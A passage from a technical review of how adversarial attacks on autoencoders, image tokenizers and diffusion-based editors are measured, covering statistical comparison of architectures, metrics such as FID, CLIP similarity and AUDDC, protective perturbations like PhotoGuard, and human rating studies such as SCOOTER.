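where k = 4 is the number of models and N = 3 the number of datasets. This comes to 2.71. The largest possible difference is 3, so the test could separate only a model that always came first from one that always came last. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets" for all Pairwise Comparisons*, propose more powerful procedures for comparing every model with every other.

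Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to these tests because the result for two models depends on which others are in the comparison. In one of their examples, two classifiers each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, and a direct test finds no difference. Adding three other classifiers makes the difference between the first two significant.

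The autoencoders show the same effect on a small scale. When the two models are ranked only against each other, the simple VAE has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67, because it wins on two of the three datasets. They tie in the table above because DRAW without attention falls between them on MNIST and pushes the simple VAE down a place. Benavoli and colleagues also warn against entering a new method alongside several weaker versions, since these push a competitor further down whenever the new method wins. DRAW with its attention or recurrence removed is such a weaker version. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models separately with the Wilcoxon or the sign test, but with three datasets neither test can give a p-value below 0.25.

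Ranks also discard the size of a difference. On SVHN the simple VAE beats the convolutional one by one point, which counts as much as any other one-place lead. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) multiplies each rank by a weight to try to correct this. The weight is the distance from the best to the worst score, divided by the model's own distance from the worst, with a special rule for the worst model. Applied to the MNIST column, the formula turns scores of 69, 35, 29 and 27 into weighted ranks of 1, 10.5, 63 and 147. The 34-point gap between the top two scores becomes 9.5, while the 2-point gap between the bottom two becomes 84. For scores like these, plain differences on each dataset are easier to interpret.

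### A minimum design

A sound comparison of four architectures would need at least the following:

1. Decide before training what the claim covers and what gap would matter, for example 5 AUDDC points. Give every architecture the same tuning effort, code length and approximate number of weights, and report how well each reconstructs clean images.
2. Train at least five networks per architecture on each dataset, with different seeds. Ten networks can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so a test that reshuffles the architecture labels can reach p = 2/252, or 0.0079. Holm's correction for six comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Four networks per architecture can only reach 0.029.
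3. Use these networks as a pilot to estimate the spread between runs, then calculate how many more the chosen gap requires. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. A small pilot can easily underestimate the spread, so Knopov and Shvai recommend using an upper confidence limit for it. If five networks each from two architectures give a standard deviation of 5 points, an 80% upper limit is 6.6, and detecting a 5-point gap takes 28 networks per architecture instead of 16.
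4. Attack all the networks on the same randomly chosen image pairs, at least 20 per dataset, and keep the most damaging attack for each pair.
5. Average each network's pair scores into one number and compare those numbers, or fit the mixed-effects model to the pair scores. Report every gap with its interval for each dataset separately before giving any overall average.
6. Limit the conclusions to the datasets tested, or use at least six if the claim is about images in general.
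7. Publish the score of every network on every image pair, as Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did, so that others can repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

Comparing four architectures on three datasets with one code length requires training 60 networks, plus any more that the pilot shows are needed. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues trained 36.

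## Measuring attacks on image generators and tokenizers

An attack on a plain autoencoder can damage only the reconstruction. When the encoder feeds another model, the attack may also damage images generated from the attacked code, or the results of a later task such as labelling or captioning. An attack can do great harm in one of these places and hardly any in another. Damage is also harder to measure in generated images than in reconstructions. A reconstruction should match the input, but a request to turn the woman in a photograph into a witch has many acceptable results, so an attacked output may differ from the ordinary one and still be what the user wanted.

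### Tokens, labels and pictures

A tokenizer's encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, called embeddings, and then replaces each one with the nearest entry in the codebook. Later models receive only the chosen entries, called tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attack the embeddings before the replacement, using an untargeted latent attack that moves them as far as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

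Attacking the tokens directly would provide no gradient, because a tiny change to an embedding usually leaves its token the same. Attacking the embeddings avoids this problem and needs no labels or access to the codebook.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested three tokenizers. The version of TiTok they used most encodes a 256-by-256 image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, and FlexTok can vary the number of tokens. They put a classifier on top of each tokenizer and attacked 500 images from ten easily recognised classes. The embedding attack usually did almost as much damage as an attack through the whole classifier, but it was less effective by comparison at small values of ε.

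The tokenizers differed much more in their reconstructions than in their classification results. With changes capped at 4 and 8 brightness steps out of 255, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's stayed clearly recognisable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues judged this by eye from a few examples, so the ranking is tentative.

They also counted how many of TiTok's 128 tokens changed. FuseLIP is a model that matches images with text and relies on TiTok's tokens. The next table separates the attacks that fooled FuseLIP from those that failed.

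| FuseLIP version and cap | Tokens changed, attack succeeded | Tokens changed, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| Smaller, 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| Larger, 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| Larger, 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At the higher cap, the count of changed tokens hardly distinguishes success from failure, probably because a token can change to a close neighbour. For example, if embeddings are single numbers and the codebook has the entries 0, 1 and 10, moving an embedding from 0.4 to 0.6 changes its token from 0 to 1, while moving it from 0.4 to 9 changes the token to 10. Both count as one changed token, but the second should affect the decoder's output far more. The count also misses some large moves, such as from 0.6 to 5.4, where the token stays 1.

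An attack can also change an image's predicted label without much visible change in its reconstruction. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a classifier to attack UniTok, aiming for a chosen class with perturbations capped at 8/255. The classifier mislabelled the attacked image but correctly labelled its reconstruction, which stayed close to the original. When they instead moved the embeddings towards those of a target image, the reconstruction took on visible features of the target and was also mislabelled. Token changes, label changes and visible changes are therefore separate measurements, and none can replace the others.

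The choice of attack matters as much here as it did for DRAW. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained UniTok's encoder on attacked images. At a cap of 4/255, the retrained version kept 61.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under the embedding attack. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that goes through the classifier, it kept 23.6%. (Its accuracy without any attack was 58.3%, so the first figure probably comes from a different selection of images.)

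### Perturbations that protect pictures from editing

An image editor based on latent diffusion works in four steps:

1. Encode the picture.
2. Add noise to the latent code.
3. Remove the noise gradually, guided by a text prompt.
4. Decode the result.

Many protective perturbations disrupt the first step. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, PhotoGuard. Its encoder attack is a latent attack that limits pixel changes and pushes the image's code towards a dull target, such as the code of a plain grey image. The editor still follows the prompt under this attack. When asked to place two men at a wedding, it drew two men in wedding suits, with some visible faults. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack instead pushes the finished edit towards a target picture, and in the same example the suits disappeared. This attack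 takes so much memory that Salman and colleagues compute the gradient through only a few of the denoising steps.

Among later tools, EditShield attacks the encoder, DiffusionGuard attacks the diffusion process, and AdvDM and Mist attack both, according to *DCT-Shield* (2025).

To score a protection, researchers usually edit the clean and protected pictures with the same prompt, settings and random noise, as *SPIN* (2026) does, and compare the results. With different noise, the edits would differ even without protection. Researchers measure the difference with metrics such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and count a large difference as strong protection.

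These measures can disagree here too. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) compares its own protection with an encoder attack tailored to each image. Both give a PSNR of 14.71. The new protection is clearly stronger by SSIM (0.376 compared with 0.451), but the encoder attack is slightly stronger by VIF, which estimates how much visual information survives.

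### FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. The calculation runs every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 features per image. Each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

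FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations 1 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5.

FID is low when two sets of images have the same overall mix of features, even if the images are matched to the wrong inputs. For example, if an attack made an image editor return every customer's picture to the wrong customer, the set of outputs would be unchanged and the FID would be 0.

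FID can also depend more on the mix of subjects in a set of images than on the quality of the images. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially by matching the classes that appear in the generated and real sets, without improving the images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that extra denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised a quality score for individual images but made FID worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from a shift towards simpler scenes with a single subject. An attack could presumably also raise FID by changing the mix of subjects, without spoiling any image.

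A very low FID doesn't guarantee realism either. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report that real photographs held back from training have an FID of 1.68 against ImageNet's training photographs. Many recent generators score around or below 1.5, but their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

Small samples tend to make FID too high. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) recommends usually more than 50,000 images, and *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) leaves FID out because its test set has only 100. Salman and colleagues calculated it from 60 edits:

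| Change to the picture before editing | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.75 | 19.2 | 82.6 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 14.9 | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 13.6 | 167.6 |

All three measures give the same order. Random noise of the same strength already produces an FID of 82.6, so an FID far from zero is not evidence of protection. Salman and colleagues describe the edits after random noise as almost identical to the unprotected ones. A PSNR of 19.2 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not negligible. The gap between an attack's score and the score for random noise is more informative than the attack's score alone.

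### Reconstructed and generated images

FID can score a tokenizer's reconstructions or the new images a generator makes with its tokens. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training the same generator on 11 tokenizers and finding that the two scores can differ widely. The tokenizers MaskGIT and IBQ-1024 have reconstruction FIDs of 2.28 and 2.24, but generation FIDs of 18.02 and 35.33.

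During reconstruction, the decoder receives tokens from a real image, but during generation it also receives wrong tokens because the generator makes mistakes. Qiu and colleagues imitate these mistakes with a perturbed FID. They replace between 50% and 90% of an image's tokens with random picks from the nearest codebook entries, decode the result and calculate the FID against the original images. The perturbed FIDs are 4.20 for MaskGIT and 6.37 for IBQ-1024, which ranks them correctly.

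Qiu and colleagues compare tokenizers only with others that have the same codebook size, which gives 11 pairs. The perturbed FID predicts which tokenizer generates better images in 10 of them, and the ordinary reconstruction FID in 8. This is a useful improvement, but it is small and based on few pairs. The perturbed FID also provides little information about adversarial attacks, since an attacker doesn't choose tokens at random.

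### CLIP similarity

CLIP turns both pictures and texts into vectors, and CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3). Some researchers use it to compare two pictures. *BlurGuard* (2025), for example, compares an original with its protected version. Others compare an edited picture with the prompt and count a low similarity as successful protection.

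CLIP similarity is high when the picture and the text share a subject, even if the picture is badly damaged. *DIA* (2025) warns about this and therefore adds PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. CLIP similarity can also miss the detail that matters. In an example from *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the text describes a person wearing a crown, but the unedited photograph gets a higher CLIP score than a correct edit that adds the crown.

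Evidence on how protection affects CLIP similarity is mixed. Salman and colleagues found that their diffusion attack lowered the similarity between edits and prompts. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that PhotoGuard often left this similarity unchanged or raised it. This happened for 54% of photographs when the prompt was close to the original caption, 62% when it was unrelated, and 78% when it asked for a change of artistic style.

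Tang and colleagues conclude that protection can help the person it is meant to hinder. If a perturbation only changed the edits at random, about half the scores would rise, so 54% is weak evidence and 78% is much stronger. Their finding may also be compatible with that of Salman and colleagues, who measured the attack designed to override the prompt. If Tang and colleagues used the encoder attack, the prompt would still have guided the edits.

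### When no single edit is correct

Dong and colleagues object to any score that compares the protected edit with one reference edit. When they asked an editing model to make a woman a witch, it gave the unprotected photograph heavy make-up and gave two protected versions features such as a pointed hat. Judged by PSNR against the unprotected edit, one protection seemed to work much better than the other (14.50 versus 21.32), but both had failed because both edits showed a witch.

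Dong and colleagues propose an Immunization Success Rate instead. A protection succeeds on an edit if the result doesn't match the prompt or is too damaged to use. Two versions of Gemini, Google's AI model, judge each edit, and the protection counts as successful only if both agree that it worked.

This success rate can differ between protections that score almost the same on the image measures. In a test with 500 edits and prompts that the protections had not been prepared for, SA and SDS both had a PSNR of 8.90. SA was slightly stronger by LPIPS (0.649 compared with 0.646), but its success rate was 52%, compared with 69% for SDS. The results don't include a rate for unprotected pictures. Editors sometimes fail on those too, so part of every success rate may not be due to protection.

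A comparison with a reference edit can also hide a success. Suppose that a protection makes the editor return the picture unchanged when the prompt asks for a different tie. The unchanged picture is almost identical to the reference edit, so SSIM is close to 1 and the protection appears to have failed, although the user got nothing. *Copying As Defense* (2026) uses CLIP directional similarity, which asks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the text:

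cosine of the angle between (edited image − original image) and (new description − old description), all as CLIP vectors.

It also measures the similarity between the original and edited faces, and treats low similarity as strong protection. The unchanged picture would then count as a complete failure, so even these newer scores suit some kinds of protection better than others.

Results also depend on the editor. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that protections that degraded the output of a locally run Flux model did not stop proprietary services from producing high-quality edits.

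### Eight protections, scored side by side

*Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight protections against a different misuse, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on a few pictures of one person to produce new pictures of that person. These new pictures have no originals to compare them with, so most of the scores are computed either on a whole set of pictures or on each picture alone.

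The benchmark covers 50 people, with four protected photographs each. BRISQUE measures how far a picture's statistics differ from those of natural photographs, and LIQE is a quality model trained on people's ratings. CLIP-IQAC uses CLIP to check whether the picture fits the prompt. High FID and BRISQUE scores and low LIQE and CLIP-IQAC scores indicate strong protection.

| Protection | FID | BRISQUE | LIQE | CLIP-IQAC |
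|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199.9 | 9.8 | 2.92 | 0.27 |
| ASPL | 356.4 | 6.2 | 1.02 | −0.41 |
| FSGM | 328.9 | −3.2 | 1.03 | −0.31 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 10.5 | 1.19 | −0.37 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 19.9 | 1.99 | −0.11 |

Of the eight protection tools, PhotoGuard is the strongest by BRISQUE but the weakest by LIQE and CLIP-IQAC. MetaCloak is the strongest by FID, and ASPL is the strongest by LIQE and CLIP-IQAC. With FSGM, pictures score better on BRISQUE than they do with no protection, but their LIQE scores indicate a severe loss of quality. A developer could therefore make several of these tools look best by choosing which score to report.

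The FID values also warrant caution, because Ye and colleagues list the FID without protection as 199.9 in one place and 283.1 in another. That difference of about 83 points is larger than the gap of about 52 points between the strongest and weakest protection.

### Type I attacks

Every attack so far makes a small change to the input to try to cause a large change in the output. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues instead change the input until it is meaningless while keeping the reconstruction almost the same, so that a VAE turns a picture of noise into a clean image of a 1. In terms borrowed from statistics, a Type I attack makes the network treat different things as the same, and a Type II attack makes it treat similar things as different.

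For an original x and an altered image x′, the attacker's problem is

minimise over x′: ‖dec(enc(x′)) − x‖ − λ‖x′ − x‖.

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second pushes the two inputs apart. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The next table gives average root-mean-square differences on a scale from 0 to 1, with the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error for comparison.

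| Dataset | Change to the input | Change to the reconstruction | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| CelebA | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |

On all three datasets, the attack changed the reconstruction by less than the VAE's usual reconstruction error. On CelebA, two face recognition programs also identified the reconstructions before and after the attack as the same person.

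A score based on small input distortion misses these attacks for two reasons. First, the search is limited to smaller changes than these attacks make. They change the MNIST input by an L2 distance of about 17, whereas Kuzina and colleagues capped theirs at 1. Second, even if the search went that far, the score would treat the nearly unchanged reconstruction as evidence of robustness. The reconstruction moves by an L2 distance of only about 1.7, well within the r of 4 that Camuto and colleagues allow on MNIST. On the distortion–distortion curve, an attack that leaves the reconstruction unchanged has a height of 1, which indicates a failed attack.

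The two kinds of robustness can conflict. An autoencoder that returns the same grey blur for every image withstands every Type II attack, but any two images form a Type I pair. An autoencoder that copies its input perfectly has no Type I pairs, because its output changes exactly as much as its input.

A Type I score would need a minimum input change and a maximum output change, and Sun and colleagues set a threshold for each. But distance alone can't identify a fault, because an autoencoder built to remove noise should turn even a very noisy 1 into a clean 1. The clean 1 is a fault only if the input no longer shows a 1, and a viewer or a classifier has to decide that.

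## Do the metrics agree with human judgement?

In the abstract of their 2018 article, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues write that the AUDDC "correlates well" with a visual assessment of the attacks. Their main evidence is their own inspection of images from 60 attacks, 15 on each of four networks. For each dataset, they drew five of the 20 image pairs at random. For each pair and network, they looked at the attack, out of 51, whose input distortion was closest to the average. DRAW with attention looked the most resistant and also had the highest AUDDC. Their other evidence is that the AUDDC fitted their impressions better than the slope of a regression line did.

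They don't report any outside raters, any attempt to hide which network produced which image, or a correlation coefficient. Someone guessing at random among four networks would pick the one with the highest score a quarter of the time. They also used their impressions to choose the metric, so we would expect the two to agree. The AUDDC depends on a whole curve, and a single mid-range attack shows only one point on it.

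Visual inspection and AUDDC may disagree about which dataset is hardest to attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues say it is CelebA, apparently based partly on their visual analysis, but MNIST has the higher average AUDDC, even for the combinations of network and attack that they inspected.

Other visual judgements in this field have the same weakness. Kos and colleagues counted the convincing zeros themselves, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues judged the tokenizers' reconstructions by eye. Ω and MS-SSIM conflict in the NVAE experiment, and nobody asked viewers which metric they agreed with.

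### Equal distances that look different

There are good reasons to doubt that L2 distance matches how different two images look to people. Shifting the brightness of every pixel in an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives the same L2 distance, 2.8, as turning eight pixels from black to white. Most viewers would hardly notice the shift, but eight white pixels can turn an open-topped 4 into a 9 by closing the gap at the top, if the gap is four pixels wide and the strokes are two pixels thick.

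Some attacks change what people see in an image without changing a classifier's answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made such changes to 100 MNIST digits and asked people to label the results. It found that the classifiers most robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people least often on these digits.

The vertical axis of the distortion–distortion curve has a similar problem, because a reconstruction can get closer to the target without looking more like it. Suppose the target is a 1 made of 40 white pixels. A legible copy shifted slightly to the left can be at an L2 distance of 8.9 from the target, while a completely black image is only √40, or about 6.3, away.

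Blur has the same effect on faces. If every face in a collection is at a distance D from the average face, and different faces depart from the average in unrelated ways, then two faces are about 1.41 D apart, while the blurry average face is only D from each of them. For a network with otherwise perfect reconstructions, an attack that turned every reconstruction into the average face would lower the curve from 1 to about 0.71, although nobody could recognise the target in the result.

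Finding out how often this happens in practice requires human raters. Most rating studies concern attacks on classifiers, which produce no reconstruction to rate. These studies can therefore test whether the curve's horizontal axis, input distortion, matches human judgement, but not whether the vertical axis does.

### Early rating studies

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to name the digit or object in small images. Each person saw unaltered images, images altered by an attack designed to fool only a classifier, or images altered to fool both people and the classifier. The two kinds of altered image stayed within similar limits. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

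| Dataset and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 0.1 per pixel value | 91% | 79% | 36% |

To make the MNIST images that fooled people, a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35. That is well above the eight pixels in the open 4 example, but these edits also had to fool a classifier and work on digits of every shape.

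The middle row is the most relevant to autoencoders, because the AUDDC measures input distortion by L2. Both kinds of altered image were at the same L2 distance from the originals, yet people's accuracy was 89% on one and 57% on the other. Sharif and colleagues produced this difference by starting one attack from images with a high SSIM to the original and the other from images with a low SSIM. SSIM therefore reflected a difference here that L2 did not. But SSIM can also fail, as it was higher when the researchers replaced one actor's face with another's (0.95) than when they added noise to the original photograph (0.87).

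In a laboratory study a year later, L2 matched human judgement much better. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, altered 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Eighteen people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The next table gives the rank correlation between several measures and the average ratings. The correlation is 1 if a measure puts the images in the same order as the raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

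| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| L2 distance | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.942 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| Largest change to a pixel value | 0.645 |

MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) is a metric built on a model of human vision. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel distances are unsuitable for judging what people notice, but only the last row supports this. By rank correlation, L2 does better than SSIM. It ties with PSNR because, for images of the same size, PSNR is L2 on a different scale. The linear correlation is 0.962 for PSNR and only 0.914 for L2, so that gap must come from the scale and the curve they fitted to it.

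The attacks in the two studies explain much of the difference. Fezza and colleagues' attacks all follow a classifier's gradient and range in strength from invisible to severe, so a measure of the amount of noise will do well on them. Sharif and colleagues held the amount of noise fixed and varied its arrangement, which L2 does not measure.

A learned metric did better when the kinds of change varied. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compares seven kinds of attack, including some that recolour an image or bend it slightly, at three strengths each. Raters saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs. When the two images were identical, 4.1% of answers were "different". LPIPS, computed with features from the AlexNet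 network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used a network with random weights.

Laidlaw and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.94 by averaging the LPIPS distances for each attack and comparing these averages with how often people noticed that attack. This shows that LPIPS can distinguish conspicuous attacks from subtle ones, but not that it can identify the most conspicuous image from a single attack.

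Other results from the same period are less favourable to network features. Sen and colleagues (2019) looked for the point at which people just begin to notice a change. They report in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that pixel distances, SSIM and distances between network features all failed to match it. The closest was a pixel distance that cubes the differences instead of squaring them as L2 does, but it still left a lot of variation unexplained.

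Human ratings also depend on how concentrated a distortion is. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) collected 39,680 ratings of face images from 775 people, on a scale where 5 meant the least damage. Identical images averaged only 4.49. Distortions designed to work on any face scored close to that, as did random noise, but distortions tailored to one image scored lower because they were concentrated in small areas. Root-mean-square error doesn't capture this concentration, which matters for autoencoders because targeted attacks also tailor the distortion to one image pair.

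In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants each picked the five images closest to a source image from up to 20 altered versions. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by summed pixel differences.

### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six newer attacks on an image classifier with 346 raters recruited online. These attacks have no limit on pixel changes. Three (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) recolour the image, and three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) redraw it with a diffusion model. The attacks' creators had described such changes as imperceptible.

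The images came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, which Fazlija and colleagues had checked by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. Each rater went through three stages:

1. Read the digits in five colour-vision test images. One mistake ends the session.
2. Study examples of edited photographs, then pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs.
3. Rate 106 images one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are unaltered photographs, 50 come from one attack and six check whether the rater is paying attention.

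This screening removes many people. In the first of the six experiments, 128 people took part and 74 produced usable ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues called an attack imperceptible only if an equivalence test showed that the average ratings of attacked and real images differed by less than 0.2 points. They based this margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied across repeated random samples of 50 raters.

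All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. The last two columns of the table concern single images. The first of these columns gives the average number of ratings per attacked image, calculated from the published totals. The second gives the rank correlation between the ratings and TOPIQ, a learned metric that compares an image with its original.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Attacked images | Real images | Ratings per attacked image | Correlation with TOPIQ |
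|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 | 0.459 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 3.4 | −0.057 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.127 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.267 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 10.4 | 0.097 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 2.3 | 0.135 |

Even for AdvPP, the hardest attack to spot, the gap between real and attacked images was 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. Raters also trusted real photographs less in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, probably because subtler alterations made them suspicious of every image. An image's rating therefore depends partly on which other images the rater sees.

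Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics with the human ratings, including PSNR (which is closely related to L2), SSIM, MS-SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ agreed with the ratings most consistently and came first for four of the six attacks, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one of them. PSNR was the best metric for NCF, at 0.149, and SSIM was the worst for SemAdv, at 0.071.

These correlations probably somewhat understate how well the metrics match human judgement, because an average of two ratings is a noisy measure of what people think. If 30% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between images, an average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.46. Even a metric that tracked people's true opinion perfectly would then correlate with that average at only √0.46, or 0.68. With ten ratings, the maximum would be 0.90. Noise alone can't explain the low values, though,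 because TOPIQ's correlation is only 0.097 on AdvPP, which has the most ratings per image.

The metrics also measure something different from what the raters judged. They compare an altered image with its original, whereas the raters saw one image at a time and judged whether it looked edited. If an attack turns a red car blue, the distance between the two images is large, but a rater who sees only the blue car has no reason to suspect an edit.

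The narrow range of strengths also matters, because a metric that correlates strongly with ratings over a wide range of damage can correlate weakly over a narrow one. In Fezza and colleagues' study, a metric correlated with ratings at 0.95 over a wide range. If all the images came from a band a tenth as wide, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would drop to about 0.29.

Measures that compare whole sets of images did even worse. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance like FID, but with features from a newer network. It ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to the raters, with NCF closest to real photographs and AdvPP furthest away. This may be largely due to sample size, since small samples tend to inflate such distances. Only successful attacks counted, which left about 2,700 images for NCF and 241 for AdvPP.

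They also tried replacing the raters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which cost about $5 per attack instead of $293. It recognised 96% of the real photographs and about 90% or more of the images from four attacks, but only 61% of the ACA images and 29% of the AdvPP images. These were the two attacks that had made people unsure.

Human ratings can also conflict with one another. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested its cAdv attack in a user study, where a preference of 0.5 for the attacked image would mean that people could not tell it from a real one. cAdv scored 0.476 and a stronger version scored 0.437. In SCOOTER, the same attack was one of the two easiest to spot. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their classifier, which was hard to fool because its training included attacked images, forced the attacks to make cruder changes. Human ratings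 of an attack, like its AUDDC, therefore depend on the network being attacked.

SCOOTER's results apply only indirectly, and only to the input side of an attack on an autoencoder. Its attacks recolour and redraw photographs, while most attacks on autoencoders add a limited amount of distortion to the pixels. Fezza and colleagues' images are closer to what most autoencoder attacks produce.

### What raters have judged on the output side

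No published study appears to have asked independent raters to judge the reconstructions of attacked autoencoders. Two papers on learned image compression come close. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) attacked six learned compressors and scored the reconstructions with PSNR and MS-SSIM. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) used human raters, but on reconstructions of unattacked images. The raters chose between two reconstructions without knowing which compressor had made each one, and a formula like the one used to rank chess players converted their choices into scores.

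The closest study with both attacks and human raters is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024), which used images from generators. It tested three tools that add perturbations to artwork so that a generator trained on it can't copy the artist's style. Raters compared an image from a generator trained on protected art, usually after an attempt to remove the protection, with one from a generator trained on unprotected art. In one group of questions they chose which image looked better, and in another they chose which better matched the artist's style, regardless of quality.

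The study covered ten artists, with ten prompts for each and five raters per comparison. The score is the share of answers that favour the image from protected art. A score of 50% means the protection made no visible difference, and a score near 0% means it worked. With the best single method of removing the protection, the median score across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The answers on quality and on style were very similar.

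Raters who click at random also produce a score of 50%, so with a target of 50%, careless raters would make a protection look as if it had failed. Hönig and colleagues filtered out low-quality answers partly for this reason. Each artist's score for one method is also based on only 50 answers per question, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if all the answers are independent.

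These ratings can't validate a metric for reconstructions. The raters could only say which of two generated pictures they preferred, because a picture of an astronaut in some artist's style has no correct version. With a reconstruction, raters can be asked which image it shows.

### How to test the metrics against people

In the compression scenario, an attack has to fool both the sender, who sees only the altered input, and the receiver, who sees only the reconstruction. A test of the AUDDC should therefore check whether each of them is fooled.

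For the input, raters should judge whether the image looks altered. They should see it alone, mixed in with an equal number of unaltered images, and answer on a scale like SCOOTER's. Showing the original beside it, as Fezza and colleagues did, would make the alteration easier to spot than it is for the sender. The set should also include images with random noise of the same L2 size, to test whether people notice the attack itself or just the amount of change.

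To evaluate the output, researchers could ask raters which image the reconstruction shows. Raters would see it next to the original, the target and two unrelated images from the same dataset, and choose one of the four or "none of these". Without the last option, raters who saw only a blur would have to guess, and a quarter of them would pick the target by chance. For digits, researchers could also show the reconstruction alone and ask which digit it is. That would test whether people read it as the target's digit, while the choice of images tests whether it looks like the target image.

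Different raters should judge the altered inputs and the outputs, since someone who has seen the altered input knows what to look for in the output. Raters should also see each network's ordinary reconstruction of the target. If only 60% of them recognise the target in that reconstruction, an attack whose output 55% recognise as the target is about as successful as it could be.

The AUDDC summarises a whole curve, so the raters need to judge attacks of several strengths on each image pair. Here is an invented example with three:

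| Attack strength | Senders who suspect nothing | Receivers who see the target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

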